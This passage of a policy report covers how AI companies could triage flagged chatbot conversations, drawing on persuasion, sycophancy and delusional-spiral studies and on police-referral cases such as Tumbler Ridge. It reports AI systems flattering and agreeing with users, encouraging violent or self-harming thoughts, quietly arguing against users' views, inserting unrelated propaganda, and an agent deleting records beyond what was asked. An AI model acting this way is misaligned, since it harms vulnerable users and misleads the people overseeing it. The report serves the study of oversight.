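The next table applies the three meanings to four invented cases. The points are for the chatbot's answer alone.

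| Case | Urging: FABLE points (of 9) | Uplift | What a reviewer could usefully do |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack scene for a novel | 5 | Almost none | Dismiss it |
| A safety question about household chemicals | 0 | Almost none | Dismiss it |
| A threat that names a place and date | 0 | Almost none | Escalate it immediately |
| Advice to stop taking a medicine | 1 | None | Get the advice corrected |

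A novelist asks for a chapter in which a rebel leader tells a crowd to storm the governor's palace at dawn on Friday and kill him. The chapter scores points for its call to action, arrangements, urgency, threat and sense of injustice, but it wouldn't help anyone planning a real attack. People sometimes claim to be writing fiction to get answers a chatbot would otherwise refuse, so the reviewer should check whether the details serve the story. Readers won't notice whether the guards at a real building change shift at 6:40 or 7:10, so if a novelist insists on knowing, the request deserves closer review.

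A parent asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The answer has to name them, so software that looks for toxic chemicals may well flag it, but the same warning is on the bottles. If the parent had written the day before about wanting to poison a neighbour, the case would be serious, but the reason to escalate it would be the threat, because the answer would still have added almost nothing.

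The person who names a place and date writes that on Friday at noon a former manager will pay for what she did, gives her name and the office address, and asks which bus goes there. The chatbot gives the bus number. A reviewer who scored only that answer would see public transport information. The user's messages earn at least four points, for the arrangements, the identifying details, the time limit and the threat. The company should tell the police if the case meets its referral threshold, which is its standard for reporting a user, but a person should read the case well before Friday either way.

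A place and date don't mean much by themselves, since someone who wants a leaflet for a demonstration outside the same office on the same day would also supply both. The threat distinguishes the two requests, but even that has to be read in context, because "she'll pay for it" might refer to an employment tribunal. OpenAI gives this as a reason for human review, since automated systems may pick up signs of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance". FABLE's points don't capture intent either. The novel gets five points and the real threat gets four, because the questions don't account for fiction.

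The medicine case is closest to the false claims that FABLE was designed for. A patient asks whether some heart tablets might be causing a cough, and the chatbot wrongly says to stop taking them. The patient had no wish to harm anyone, and the answer creates the intention to stop, as a post might. The uplift is zero because anybody can stop taking a tablet. Of the nine questions, only the one about a call to action identifies the danger, which is a good reason to keep it despite its poor record on instructions.

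There is some evidence that people act on bad medical promises. *Fact checking what matters* cites a 2014 study of people with HIV in Tanzania, which found that those who sought a cure from a well-known healer adhered less closely to their medication. The chatbot's mistake is more urgent if the medicine is dangerous to stop suddenly, or if the mistake recurs, since other patients may be getting the same advice.

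Uplift is close to zero in all four cases, although two of them need a reviewer's attention. Ranking by uplift is useful for conversations about weapons, where the user's lack of knowledge may be the main obstacle, but it works poorly for threats and bad advice, where the user already has the means.

### When the output is the action

An AI agent can take actions as well as write text. It might send emails, move money, change files or operate equipment, and there may be no later step where a person decides whether to follow its answer.

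Some AI agents already work in laboratories. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a system built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments and coordinate the instruments that carry them out. People still prepare the chemicals, restock supplies and deal with some equipment failures, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not cells or animals. Turner notes that this doesn't show a novice could do anything dangerous with such a system. But many novices in the 2025 trial failed because of the work they had to do themselves, much of which a laboratory like this would do for them.

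FABLE's questions are nearly useless for AI agents that take actions. If an agent deletes a clinic's appointment records, its output may be a log line that reads "4,212 files removed". That line contains no call to action, so it would score zero. Uplift fits better, but it no longer depends much on the user's skill, because the agent supplies the skill. It is limited instead by what the agent can do and which accounts and machines it can reach.

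The most important fact for the reviewer is how far the action has got. Three flagged cases might each involve the same 50,000 fraudulent emails. In the first, the agent has written the emails and is waiting for the user to approve them. In the second, it has scheduled them for six o'clock this evening. In the third, it sent them yesterday. The reviewer should probably open the scheduled emails first, because they will go out unless somebody stops them. The ones already sent may come next, if there is still time to warn the recipients.

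Intent can also be missing. The user whose agent deleted the clinic's records may have asked it only to free up disk space. Restoring the files and restricting the agent's access might then help a lot, but banning the user would not. The reviewer would need to compare the user's request with the agent's actions, so the log matters at least as much as the chat.

An agent can also finish before anyone opens the case. Deleting 4,212 files takes a few seconds, so a reviewer would be too late even if the case were first in the queue. For actions that are quick and hard to undo, the company would have to make the agent wait for approval before it starts.

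## What do believability, exploitativeness and fragmentation mean in a private conversation?

A chatbot that wrongly tells a patient to stop taking heart tablets does harm only if the patient believes it, whereas an agent that deletes a clinic's records does the same damage whether or not anyone believes what it writes. FABLE's believability questions cover whether people believe a message, and its questions on exploitativeness and fragmentation also concern how a message affects people's minds. But Sehat and colleagues wrote all of these questions for posts published to an audience.

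The table sorts the 29 questions by how well they fit a private chat.

| Dimension | Works as written | Needs rewording | Drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believability (12 questions) | No good public information refuting the claim; no expert consensus; a personal or persuasive tone; images or other rich formats as evidence; a reference to how widely people believe it | Missing citations; an appeal to a community's values; the poster's credentials | The poster's followers; the outlet's editorial control; imposter accounts; the styling of a news site |
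| Exploitativeness (11) | Fear or unease; complicated content; a less common language; a region where the harm could be worse | Children; older people; veterans; isolation; powerlessness; disenfranchisement; a group with a history of conspiracy theories | None |
| Fragmentation (6) | A larger story about how the world works; distrust of public institutions, science, the media or other people; an attack on an election | None | None |

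### Believability when nobody is posting

Four of the believability questions have the same answer for every output of a given chatbot, so they can't help rank those outputs. Two of these four are among the three that Sehat and colleagues recommend for a quick assessment, so a reviewer in a hurry would have only one useful question left.

FABLE defines believability in relation to a particular community, and in a chat that community is one person. Where a post appeals to a community's shared values, a chatbot's answer appeals to what the user has already said, for instance that drug companies can't be trusted. The answer's apparent expertise takes the place of the poster's credentials. A user can ask a chatbot to reply as a cardiologist, and it will write fluently in that role even though it has no medical degree.

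The question about citations scores chatbot messages in the wrong direction. A message gets a point for giving no evidence, but chatbots persuade people largely by giving a lot of it. A reviewer would do better to ask whether the evidence is real and supports the conclusion.

The reviewer can also see how the reader responded, which a fact-checker often can't. If the patient writes back "Thanks, I'll stop tonight", that reply is better evidence of belief than anything in the answer.

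### How far chatbots change people's minds

The largest experiments on this question involved 76,977 adults in the UK. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues, and measured people's agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. At least a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

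Telling models to concentrate on information worked better than any other technique the researchers tried. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the user added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. A reviewer therefore has little reason to give personal tailoring much weight, although these models had only a person's opinion and a few demographic details to work with, not months of private conversation.

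The more persuasive set-ups also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told the most persuasive version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Across all the experiments, 16% of claims from the average set-up were inaccurate, as were about 30% of claims from the most persuasive ones. The falsehoods may have been a by-product, though, because a model told to invent evidence was no more persuasive than one told to use facts.

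*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 such claims, and its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

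Listeners were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied. A reviewer therefore can't take a user's lack of objection as evidence that the answer was true.

The AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. That is reassuring about political opinions, but a patient could act on bad advice the same evening, before its influence fades.

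### True sentences and false conclusions

Checking an answer sentence by sentence can miss the deception. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version without the usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version was about as effective in both directions.

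The researchers then told the ordinary model to use only accurate arguments. Belief in the theory rose by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against it. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5.1 to 11.5 points, depending on the study. A model can mislead with true facts by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out the context.

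Costello and colleagues also found that an immediate correction left people less convinced than they had been at the start. A stranger may correct a public post, but nobody else is there to do so in a private chat, so a reviewer could reasonably treat the lack of any challenge as a risk. The evidence is indirect, because the correction in the study came from a second AI conversation and not from other readers.

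Fact-checkers who monitor social media could also miss most of the change in these beliefs. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 23.2 points, but the share of people willing to post in favour of them rose by only 8.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

Belief and action need separate scores. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlations between the two effects were close to zero. The AI mainly changed the attitudes of people who had been unconvinced, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed.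 An answer can therefore be dangerous without changing anyone's mind, if it prompts a user who already wants to act to go ahead.

Believability has no bearing on some of the most dangerous outputs. A chatbot's working instructions for a nerve agent are dangerous because they are correct. They would even earn a point under FABLE, since no good public information refutes them. A reviewer should skip this dimension for instructions that work and for threats. The danger of a threat depends on whether the user means it, which has little to do with whether the user trusts the chatbot's answer.

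### When the harm comes from agreement

A fact-checker scoring exploitativeness looks for a message that preys on somebody, such as an advertisement that frightens pensioners into buying gold. Chatbot answers rarely address pensioners as a group, but a user may mention being 82. Seven of the eleven questions therefore have to be about the user instead of the message. For example, the reviewer would ask whether the user has written something like "you're the only one I can talk to", rather than whether the answer mentions isolation.

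Fear is still worth checking for, but a comforting answer can do as much damage as a frightening one. Suppose a woman writes that her sister has turned the whole family against her, and the chatbot agrees that she should cut them all off. Nobody designed that answer to exploit her, and it may seem kind.

Researchers call this habit of excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models told 51% of them, on average, that they were not.

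The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either an over-agreeable model or one that pushed back. Those with the agreeable model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and thought its answers were better, so user ratings are a poor guide to this kind of harm. The experiment measured intentions straight after the chat, so it doesn't show how much less often people went on to apologise.

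The effects held across personality types, demographic groups and attitudes to AI, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that an agreeable answer is harmless because the user seems stable. Vulnerability is still a good reason to move a case up the queue, because the same bad advice can do more harm to a vulnerable person, such as someone who is already thinking about suicide.

### Long conversations with people in distress

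Some of the most detailed evidence comes from people who say that a chatbot harmed them. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 such users. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

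Romantic messages and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. Such messages may keep people talking, or they may emerge once people have talked for a long time. Most of the users were volunteers who had already come to harm, many of them from a support group, so the percentages don't describe ordinary chats. OpenAI's estimates of distress among its weekly users are a better guide to how many people might be at risk.

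A later study, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the length of a conversation changes how a model behaves. It replayed 589 stretches of conversation from 18 harmed users to a range of older and newer models. Each model saw the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote its own reply, which another AI model scored. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. This rose to 41.1% when the models also saw 350 earlier messages from the same conversation.

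Even after accounting for the content of earlier replies, 100 extra messages raised the model's rate of delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false belief, by about four percentage points. So the model doesn't seem to have been just copying bad replies from earlier in the chat.

Newer models were not reliably better. On the same conversations, GPT-4-turbo showed delusional behaviour in 32.3% of its replies, its successor GPT-4o in about 50%, and the much later GPT-5.4 in 15.6%. Signs of an inappropriate personal relationship were about twice as common in Claude Opus 4.7 as in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If a review team relaxes its checks because a newer model has arrived, the harm it cares about most could have become more common.

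Other research describes the same gradual process. *AI Psychosis* (2026) warns that individually harmless replies can add up to a pattern that reinforces delusions. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes how long-term comfort and empathy can make someone dependent on a chatbot without any obvious violation. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), simulated users show either distress alone or distress with a delusion over 16-turn conversations, and an AI judge scores safety and empathy separately at every turn. Reviewers could also score the two separately, since a warm reply isn't necessarily safe.

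### Scoring the whole conversation

When a chatbot says "That takes courage" to somebody who is quitting their job, a reviewer who sees only the last exchange can't tell whether the reply is dangerous. It is a good reply if the person hates the job, but a dangerous one if they are resigning to promote a theory of physics that the chatbot has praised for three weeks.

Adding up message scores doesn't solve the problem. Suppose software scores every reply from 0 to 10 and flags any that reaches 7. The physics conversation has 200 flattering replies that each score 2, so none is flagged. Another user's conversation has 199 harmless replies that score 0 and one reply that encourages self-harm and scores 10. The totals are 400 for the physics conversation and 10 for the other, so ranking by total would put the conversation that encourages self-harm far lower.

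| Conversation | Highest score | Average score | Flagged at 7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks of flattery | 2 | 2 | No |
| One reply encouraging self-harm | 10 | 0.05 | Yes |

Ranking by the highest score never brings the flattery to reviewers' attention, and ranking by the average puts it far above the encouragement to self-harm. A company needs to keep the highest score for sudden dangers and add a judgement of how the conversation has developed, such as whether the user has become more certain while the chatbot has stopped disagreeing. Length alone would be a poor substitute for that judgement, because a novelist may exchange thousands of harmless messages with a chatbot about one book.

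Sometimes a reviewer needs to see more than one conversation. A user in the chat logs asked for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, then pasted it into several new conversations and kept refining it. Each new chat looked like a fresh start, though it continued the same relationship. OpenAI has its reviewers consider behaviour over time, which would help in a case like this.

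It is impractical for a reviewer to read a user's whole history. The 19 users' records averaged about 20,600 messages each, which would take almost 29 hours to read at five seconds a message. Software therefore has to scan most of the history and choose passages for the reviewer. Choosing only the highest-scoring passages would defeat the purpose. Passages from the beginning, the middle and the past few days would show the reviewer what had changed.

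The software will make mistakes too. In the replay study, the AI judge's method had agreed with human annotators only 77.9% of the time. Reading more of a conversation also intrudes more on privacy, which is a reason to let software score whole conversations but show reviewers only as much as they need.

### Can one chat damage public trust?

All six fragmentation questions make sense in a chat, but a "yes" may mean very little. A student who asks for an essay on why people have lost faith in parliament, newspapers and scientific advice could get an answer that scores three points but needs no review. Sehat and colleagues accept that a society may need some distrust. They were concerned about repeated questioning of institutions, combined with false information. They call the effect "accumulative", and fragmentation is the only dimension for which they offer no short-cut questions.

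Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, show how little one chat may reveal. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever there was an opening. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved another group's attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much.

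The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the first group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. Where it came up, the sentences that named it typically totalled 54 words. A reviewer opening one of these chats would have found a passing remark about basic income in a discussion of, say, redundancy pay, and nothing that justified putting the chat in the review queue.

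The same remark is much easier to interpret across many answers. Suppose a neutral model criticises public institutions in 10% of its answers to a set of questions, and a slanted one does so in 13%. One critical answer is only 1.3 times as likely to come from the slanted model, which is very weak evidence. With 2,000 answers from each, the three-point gap would be about three times its standard error, so chance would be unlikely to explain it.

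Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could ask a chatbot the same questions over time and watch for more political answers. The great advantage is that nobody has to read users' chats. Scoring individual conversations for distrust would require a company to monitor its customers' opinions of the government, and many of the people it flagged would simply be critics.

Some social harm can be seen only by comparing groups. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week trial that divided 1,400 American adults between an over-agreeable AI, two other kinds of AI and no AI. Those using AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions. The effect in the title is a change in how people feel about dealing with each other, which a reviewer could not detect by reading a single session.

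There is still a case for keeping fragmentation in the queue. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. One of those answers was enough to show that something had gone wrong, so there was no good reason to wait for a quarterly study.

Averages can also hide harm to a small group. If a model encourages distrust only in users who already believe in a plot against them, the average across millions of users will barely change. One of the 19 users in the chat logs came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to be killed. Distrust of an institution was central to that case, but the reason to open it immediately was the threat of violence, which a reviewer would score under severity anyway.

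It is probably better to give fragmentation no points in the daily queue and to study it regularly, using test questions and grouped conversations. Reviewers would still need a quick way to report a strange answer to the people running those studies. The studies would also have to be frequent around elections, since a slant that lasted only the week before a vote could begin and end between two studies.

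The final table sets out what could replace the fact-checker's evidence in each dimension, and how well research supports it.

| Dimension | What a fact-checker looks at | What an AI reviewer could look at | Evidence for the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believability | The outlet, its followers and its styling; whether public information refutes the claim | How many factual claims the answer makes and whether they support its conclusion; the user's reply; whether anybody has challenged it | Strong for the number of claims, from both persuasion studies by Hackenburg and colleagues; weak for personal tailoring; indirect for the lack of a challenge, from Costello and colleagues |
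| Exploitativeness | Whether the message targets vulnerable people or plays on fear | Signs of vulnerability in the user's messages; growing agreement over the whole conversation | Good for the effects of agreement, from experiments by Cheng and colleagues; narrower for long conversations, from the 18 users' chats that Moore and colleagues replayed |
| Fragmentation | Whether the message feeds a longer story of distrust | Repeated test questions and large samples, outside the daily queue | Velez and colleagues show that a slant can be nearly invisible in one chat; they propose audits but did not test them |

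## What can each kind of reviewer do, and what does a mistake cost?

Ranking cases helps only if reviewers can do something useful about the ones they open. Essentially all fact-checkers can do is publish what they found. AI companies have several options, from banning a user to calling the police, and some do far more damage than others when a reviewer is wrong.

### Publishing can spread the claim

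When VERA Files rated the turmeric claim false, it could not take the reel down or contact the people who had watched it. It could only publish its evidence and hope some of them saw it. A platform that works with fact-checkers may add a warning label to a post or show it to fewer people, but the platform makes that decision. Since Meta ended its programme in the United States, fact-checkers there can no longer count on Facebook to do either.

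Publishing a fact check can also do harm, especially when few people have heard the claim. Suppose 300 people have seen a rumour and 20,000 read a fact check of it. If one reader in 200 later remembers the rumour but forgets that it was false, the fact check has created 100 believers, perhaps more than the rumour had before. If three million people had already seen the rumour, another 100 believers would hardly matter. Fact-checkers therefore often leave even a potentially harmful claim alone while its audience is small.

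Waiting is risky because the claim may spread widely overnight. A checker can reduce the risk by doing the research early and holding the article back. A newsroom with a WhatsApp tipline can also reply only to the people who sent in the claim, since they have already seen it.

A fact-checker can read a public post without intruding on anyone, and has to worry about giving it publicity only when deciding whether to publish. A chatbot company can correct a wrong answer without publicising it, but its reviewers intrude on a user's privacy as soon as they open a flagged conversation. If 20% of flagged conversations contain a real threat, reviewers read the private messages of four harmless users for every dangerous one they find.

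### From a dismissed flag to a changed model

| Remedy | What it can stop | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a fact check | Belief among the people who read it | An unfair blow to the speaker, or publicity for an obscure claim |
| Label or demote a post | Some of its further spread | Fewer people see a true post |
| Dismiss a flagged case | Nothing | Whatever harm the user goes on to do |
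| Ban or pause an account | Further use of that account | An innocent user loses the service |
| Alert a parent or trusted contact | Possibly self-harm or violence | A private matter reaches the family |
| Report the user to the police | An attack, if the police can act in time | An innocent person faces investigation or arrest |
| Change the model or its filters | The same answer to every user | Useful answers disappear for every user |

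A ban works better against spam than against violence, because a spammer needs the account and somebody planning a shooting usually doesn't. A ban also ends a conversation the company might have learned more from, and it alerts the user that somebody has noticed.

OpenAI has been adding milder steps. Constantin (2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously hurting someone. If that happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. A mistaken pause is a nuisance, so OpenAI can reasonably pause an account on weaker evidence than it would need to call the police.

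Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. The alert could bring in the person best placed to help, but it could also make things worse if the teenager had been writing about violence at home.

Changing the model affects the most people. In the earlier invented example, 20,000 people a week asked about ibuprofen and warfarin, and 400 of them got a dangerous answer. Teaching the model the right answer would help all 400. A hasty filter that refused the question would protect them too, but the other 19,600 would lose a correct answer.

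OpenAI accepted a downside of this kind in October 2026. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and will no longer reconstruct how an attacker obtained weapons, even if the information is elsewhere online. The limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", so they also affect historians and people who train security guards.

### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

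Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user in Canada described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account for human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police.

About a dozen employees discussed the messages, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The managers decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

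OpenAI's referral threshold was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in what they could see at the time.

On 10 February 2026 the same user, then aged 18, carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Eight people died, at least 25 were wounded, and the attacker was found dead at the scene. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the attack. Once the attacker's name was public, the company found a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed, and passed that account to the police as well.

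A better ranking would not have changed the decision in June 2025. The software had already flagged the account, people had read the messages, and some were worried enough to take the matter to senior managers, but they disagreed about what to do. Better detection of returning users might have given reviewers another chance, though O'Leary did not describe what the attacker wrote on the second account.

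The attack came seven or eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been right that nothing was imminent. Even so, its threshold would have excluded someone who was dangerous but not about to act.

A referral might not have prevented the attack either. The police would have received some violent scenarios with no clear plan, and would have needed grounds to act and a reason to stay interested for months. But the police could have looked for other evidence. The Decoder reports that the attacker had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox. OpenAI's reviewers could not see that or visit the attacker's home to ask about guns.

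OpenAI had already loosened its referral criteria by the time O'Leary wrote on 26 February. After consulting mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts, the company changed the criteria so that a case can qualify even if the user never mentions the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. The company described the same flexible criteria publicly in April.

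She also promised a direct contact point for the Canadian police and periodic checks on how readily the software flags violence. According to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later agreed to apologise to the town.

### A referral that led to an arrest

The Florida analyst gave OpenAI much more information. According to the arrest order quoted in CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* (2026), he told ChatGPT that he was tracking his former girlfriend's schedule and had bought an AR-15-style rifle, a Glock pistol and a shotgun. He named a target, a means and a deadline, so his case would probably have met even a strict reading of the old threshold.

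The police could also compare the chats with anonymous messages the woman had saved, in which detectives found details that pointed to him. She had blocked him, and he had kept contacting her from temporary numbers, 爱范儿 reports. A deputy who read the chat logs concluded that they showed rehearsal and planning, not "vague emotional outbursts", according to a *Palm Beach Post* report quoted in Berrien's *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*.

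In *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*, Colton (2026) reports the outcome from court records. On 13 August the analyst pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill. The judge withheld adjudication, so he has no felony conviction on his record. He is on probation for eight years and must wear a GPS ankle monitor for the first two. He may not own weapons or contact the woman, and he must complete a programme for people who abuse their partners.

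Nobody can know whether the referral prevented a murder. The man's lawyer described what happened as a "difficult mental health episode" and said that he was not violent and had no guns. But the stalking was already under way, so the referral helped to stop a crime whether or not he would have gone further. The judge cited the woman's agreement as the reason for allowing the plea deal.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

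OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, or about 15 a week. With 1.2 billion weekly users, that is roughly one referral a week for every 80 million users. The figure is hard to interpret further. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no figure for earlier quarters and did not say which countries were involved or how many referrals led to arrests or charges. A rise in the next quarter could mean that users had become more dangerous, that the software had improved, or that OpenAI had loosened its criteria again.

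OpenAI wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories. One was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, apparently the analyst's. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who was accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

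The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt. Depending on whether the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life or led to an innocent man being jailed, and a count of referrals would not show which.

Neither case supports the third-quarter figure. The police arrested the analyst in May, and the farmer's detention began on about 20 June, if we count back 54 days from his release.

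OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and another every six months thereafter. It will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI hasn't committed to particular figures. The most useful figures would be how many referrals the police investigated, how many they found credible, and how many they dropped.

OpenAI's existing reports cover requests that authorities send to the company, not cases that it reports on its own initiative. *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025, only one of which led OpenAI to disclose data. *Trust & transparency* lists 28 for the first half of 2026.

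Anthropic may have made referrals too. The Florida woman who used Claude as a diary came to police attention after a human review, although Anthropic hasn't confirmed the case.

### Should companies have to report threats?

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said OpenAI had an opportunity to alert the authorities and perhaps prevent the Tumbler Ridge attack. He considers it unacceptable for companies to decide alone whether to report such concerns. Giansante goes further and argues for an enforceable legal duty to report. She points out that banks have to report transactions linked to money laundering, and health professionals have to report patients they believe are seriously dangerous. An AI company sets its own threshold for reporting and faces no penalty for setting it badly.

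Both comparisons have limits. A doctor has usually met the patient and can ask more questions, whereas an AI reviewer has only what the user typed. Canadian banks send their reports to a specialist agency, FINTRAC, which analyses them before passing anything to the police. Giansante mentions reported talks between Altman and the Canadian government about letting Canadian experts assess flagged chats. This might serve a similar purpose, but those experts would soon need a triage system too.

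In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes lowering the threshold. He accepts that reporting the account would have been better in hindsight, but thinks OpenAI should be judged on whether it had a sound process and followed it. He warns that if the standard is too low, users could face police investigations over things they wrote in private. The same duty would presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online.

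Geist wants the law to make companies disclose their standards for escalating a case and publish annual totals of what they report. If the disclosed standards proved too strict, the government could then develop uniform legal standards.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy objects to mandatory reporting on different grounds. It argues that companies would have to monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that fits poorly with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Reporting also happens only when harm is already close, so the centre would prefer duties that cover how companies design their systems and assess risks beforehand.

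Emily Laidlaw, a Canadian law professor, takes a position between the two camps. She told the Lethbridge Herald (2026) that the police should look into a real concern about people's safety "even if it's not imminent", but that a law requiring companies to report every possible suspicion would be unworkable.

An invented example shows what they disagree about. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 violent conversations in a year, and ten of the users will go on to attack somebody. A strict threshold refers 200 users to the police, including four of the ten. A looser one refers 2,000, including eight of the ten. The looser threshold refers four more future attackers and 1,796 more people who would not have attacked anyone, or 449 for each additional attacker.

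If the police can stop only half of the attackers they hear about, the looser threshold prevents two more attacks, with 898 needless referrals for each attack prevented. Many people would accept that if each referral meant a brief, polite visit, but they might not if it meant armed officers at the door or 54 days in custody. Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate the real ratio, which is a strong argument for Geist's annual totals.

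A loss of privacy may also reduce safety. 爱范儿 raises the possibility that people who fear being reported will hide their violent thoughts from the chatbot. The chatbot would then have no chance to calm them down, and reviewers would have nothing to read. How often this happens is unknown.

But disclosure alone would not have changed the outcome in June 2025, because OpenAI could have published its threshold and still concluded that the account fell short of it. A legal duty to report imminent and credible threats would have made no difference either, for the same reason. The case would have gone to the police only if the threshold had been lower or OpenAI had read the messages differently.

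### What Canadian and US law requires

Canada has no law that clearly requires an AI company to alert the authorities to a dangerous user. The federal government considered a reporting requirement for online services in 2021 but did not act on it after strong opposition, Laidlaw said.

On 10 June 2026 the Canadian government introduced a broader proposal, described in the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission that could inspect and fine companies. Chatbot services would have to be transparent about their reporting thresholds in a crisis, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*.

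That is closer to Geist's position than to Giansante's. *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, a critical commentary from the civil liberties group JCCF, explains that companies would have to give the commission their criteria for escalating chats to the RCMP, "if any exist". A company without criteria would apparently have nothing to disclose. Another section of the bill would make chatbot services refer conversations about suicide or harming others to a suitable crisis service, which the JCCF fears could include the police.

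The bill leaves the question of when a company should contact the police to later regulations, according to Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34*. Those regulations could take a long time. The government must first appoint the commission's members and set up its head office, and the commission must then publish each draft regulation for comment, according to the law firm Torys (2026). When Geist last wrote about the bill's progress, MPs had debated it for three days and committee hearings had not begun.

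According to 爱范儿, the US Stored Communications Act allows a company to disclose a user's messages voluntarily in an emergency but sets no specific safety standard. The emergency must involve danger of death or serious physical injury, so a company that reported a vaguer, less urgent worry might be on weaker legal ground. By contrast, US companies must report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it.

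爱范儿 also compares the problem with *Tarasoff*, a California case from the 1970s in which a patient told his therapist he meant to kill a young woman and later killed her. The court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. Whether a similar duty could apply to a chatbot company is unsettled.

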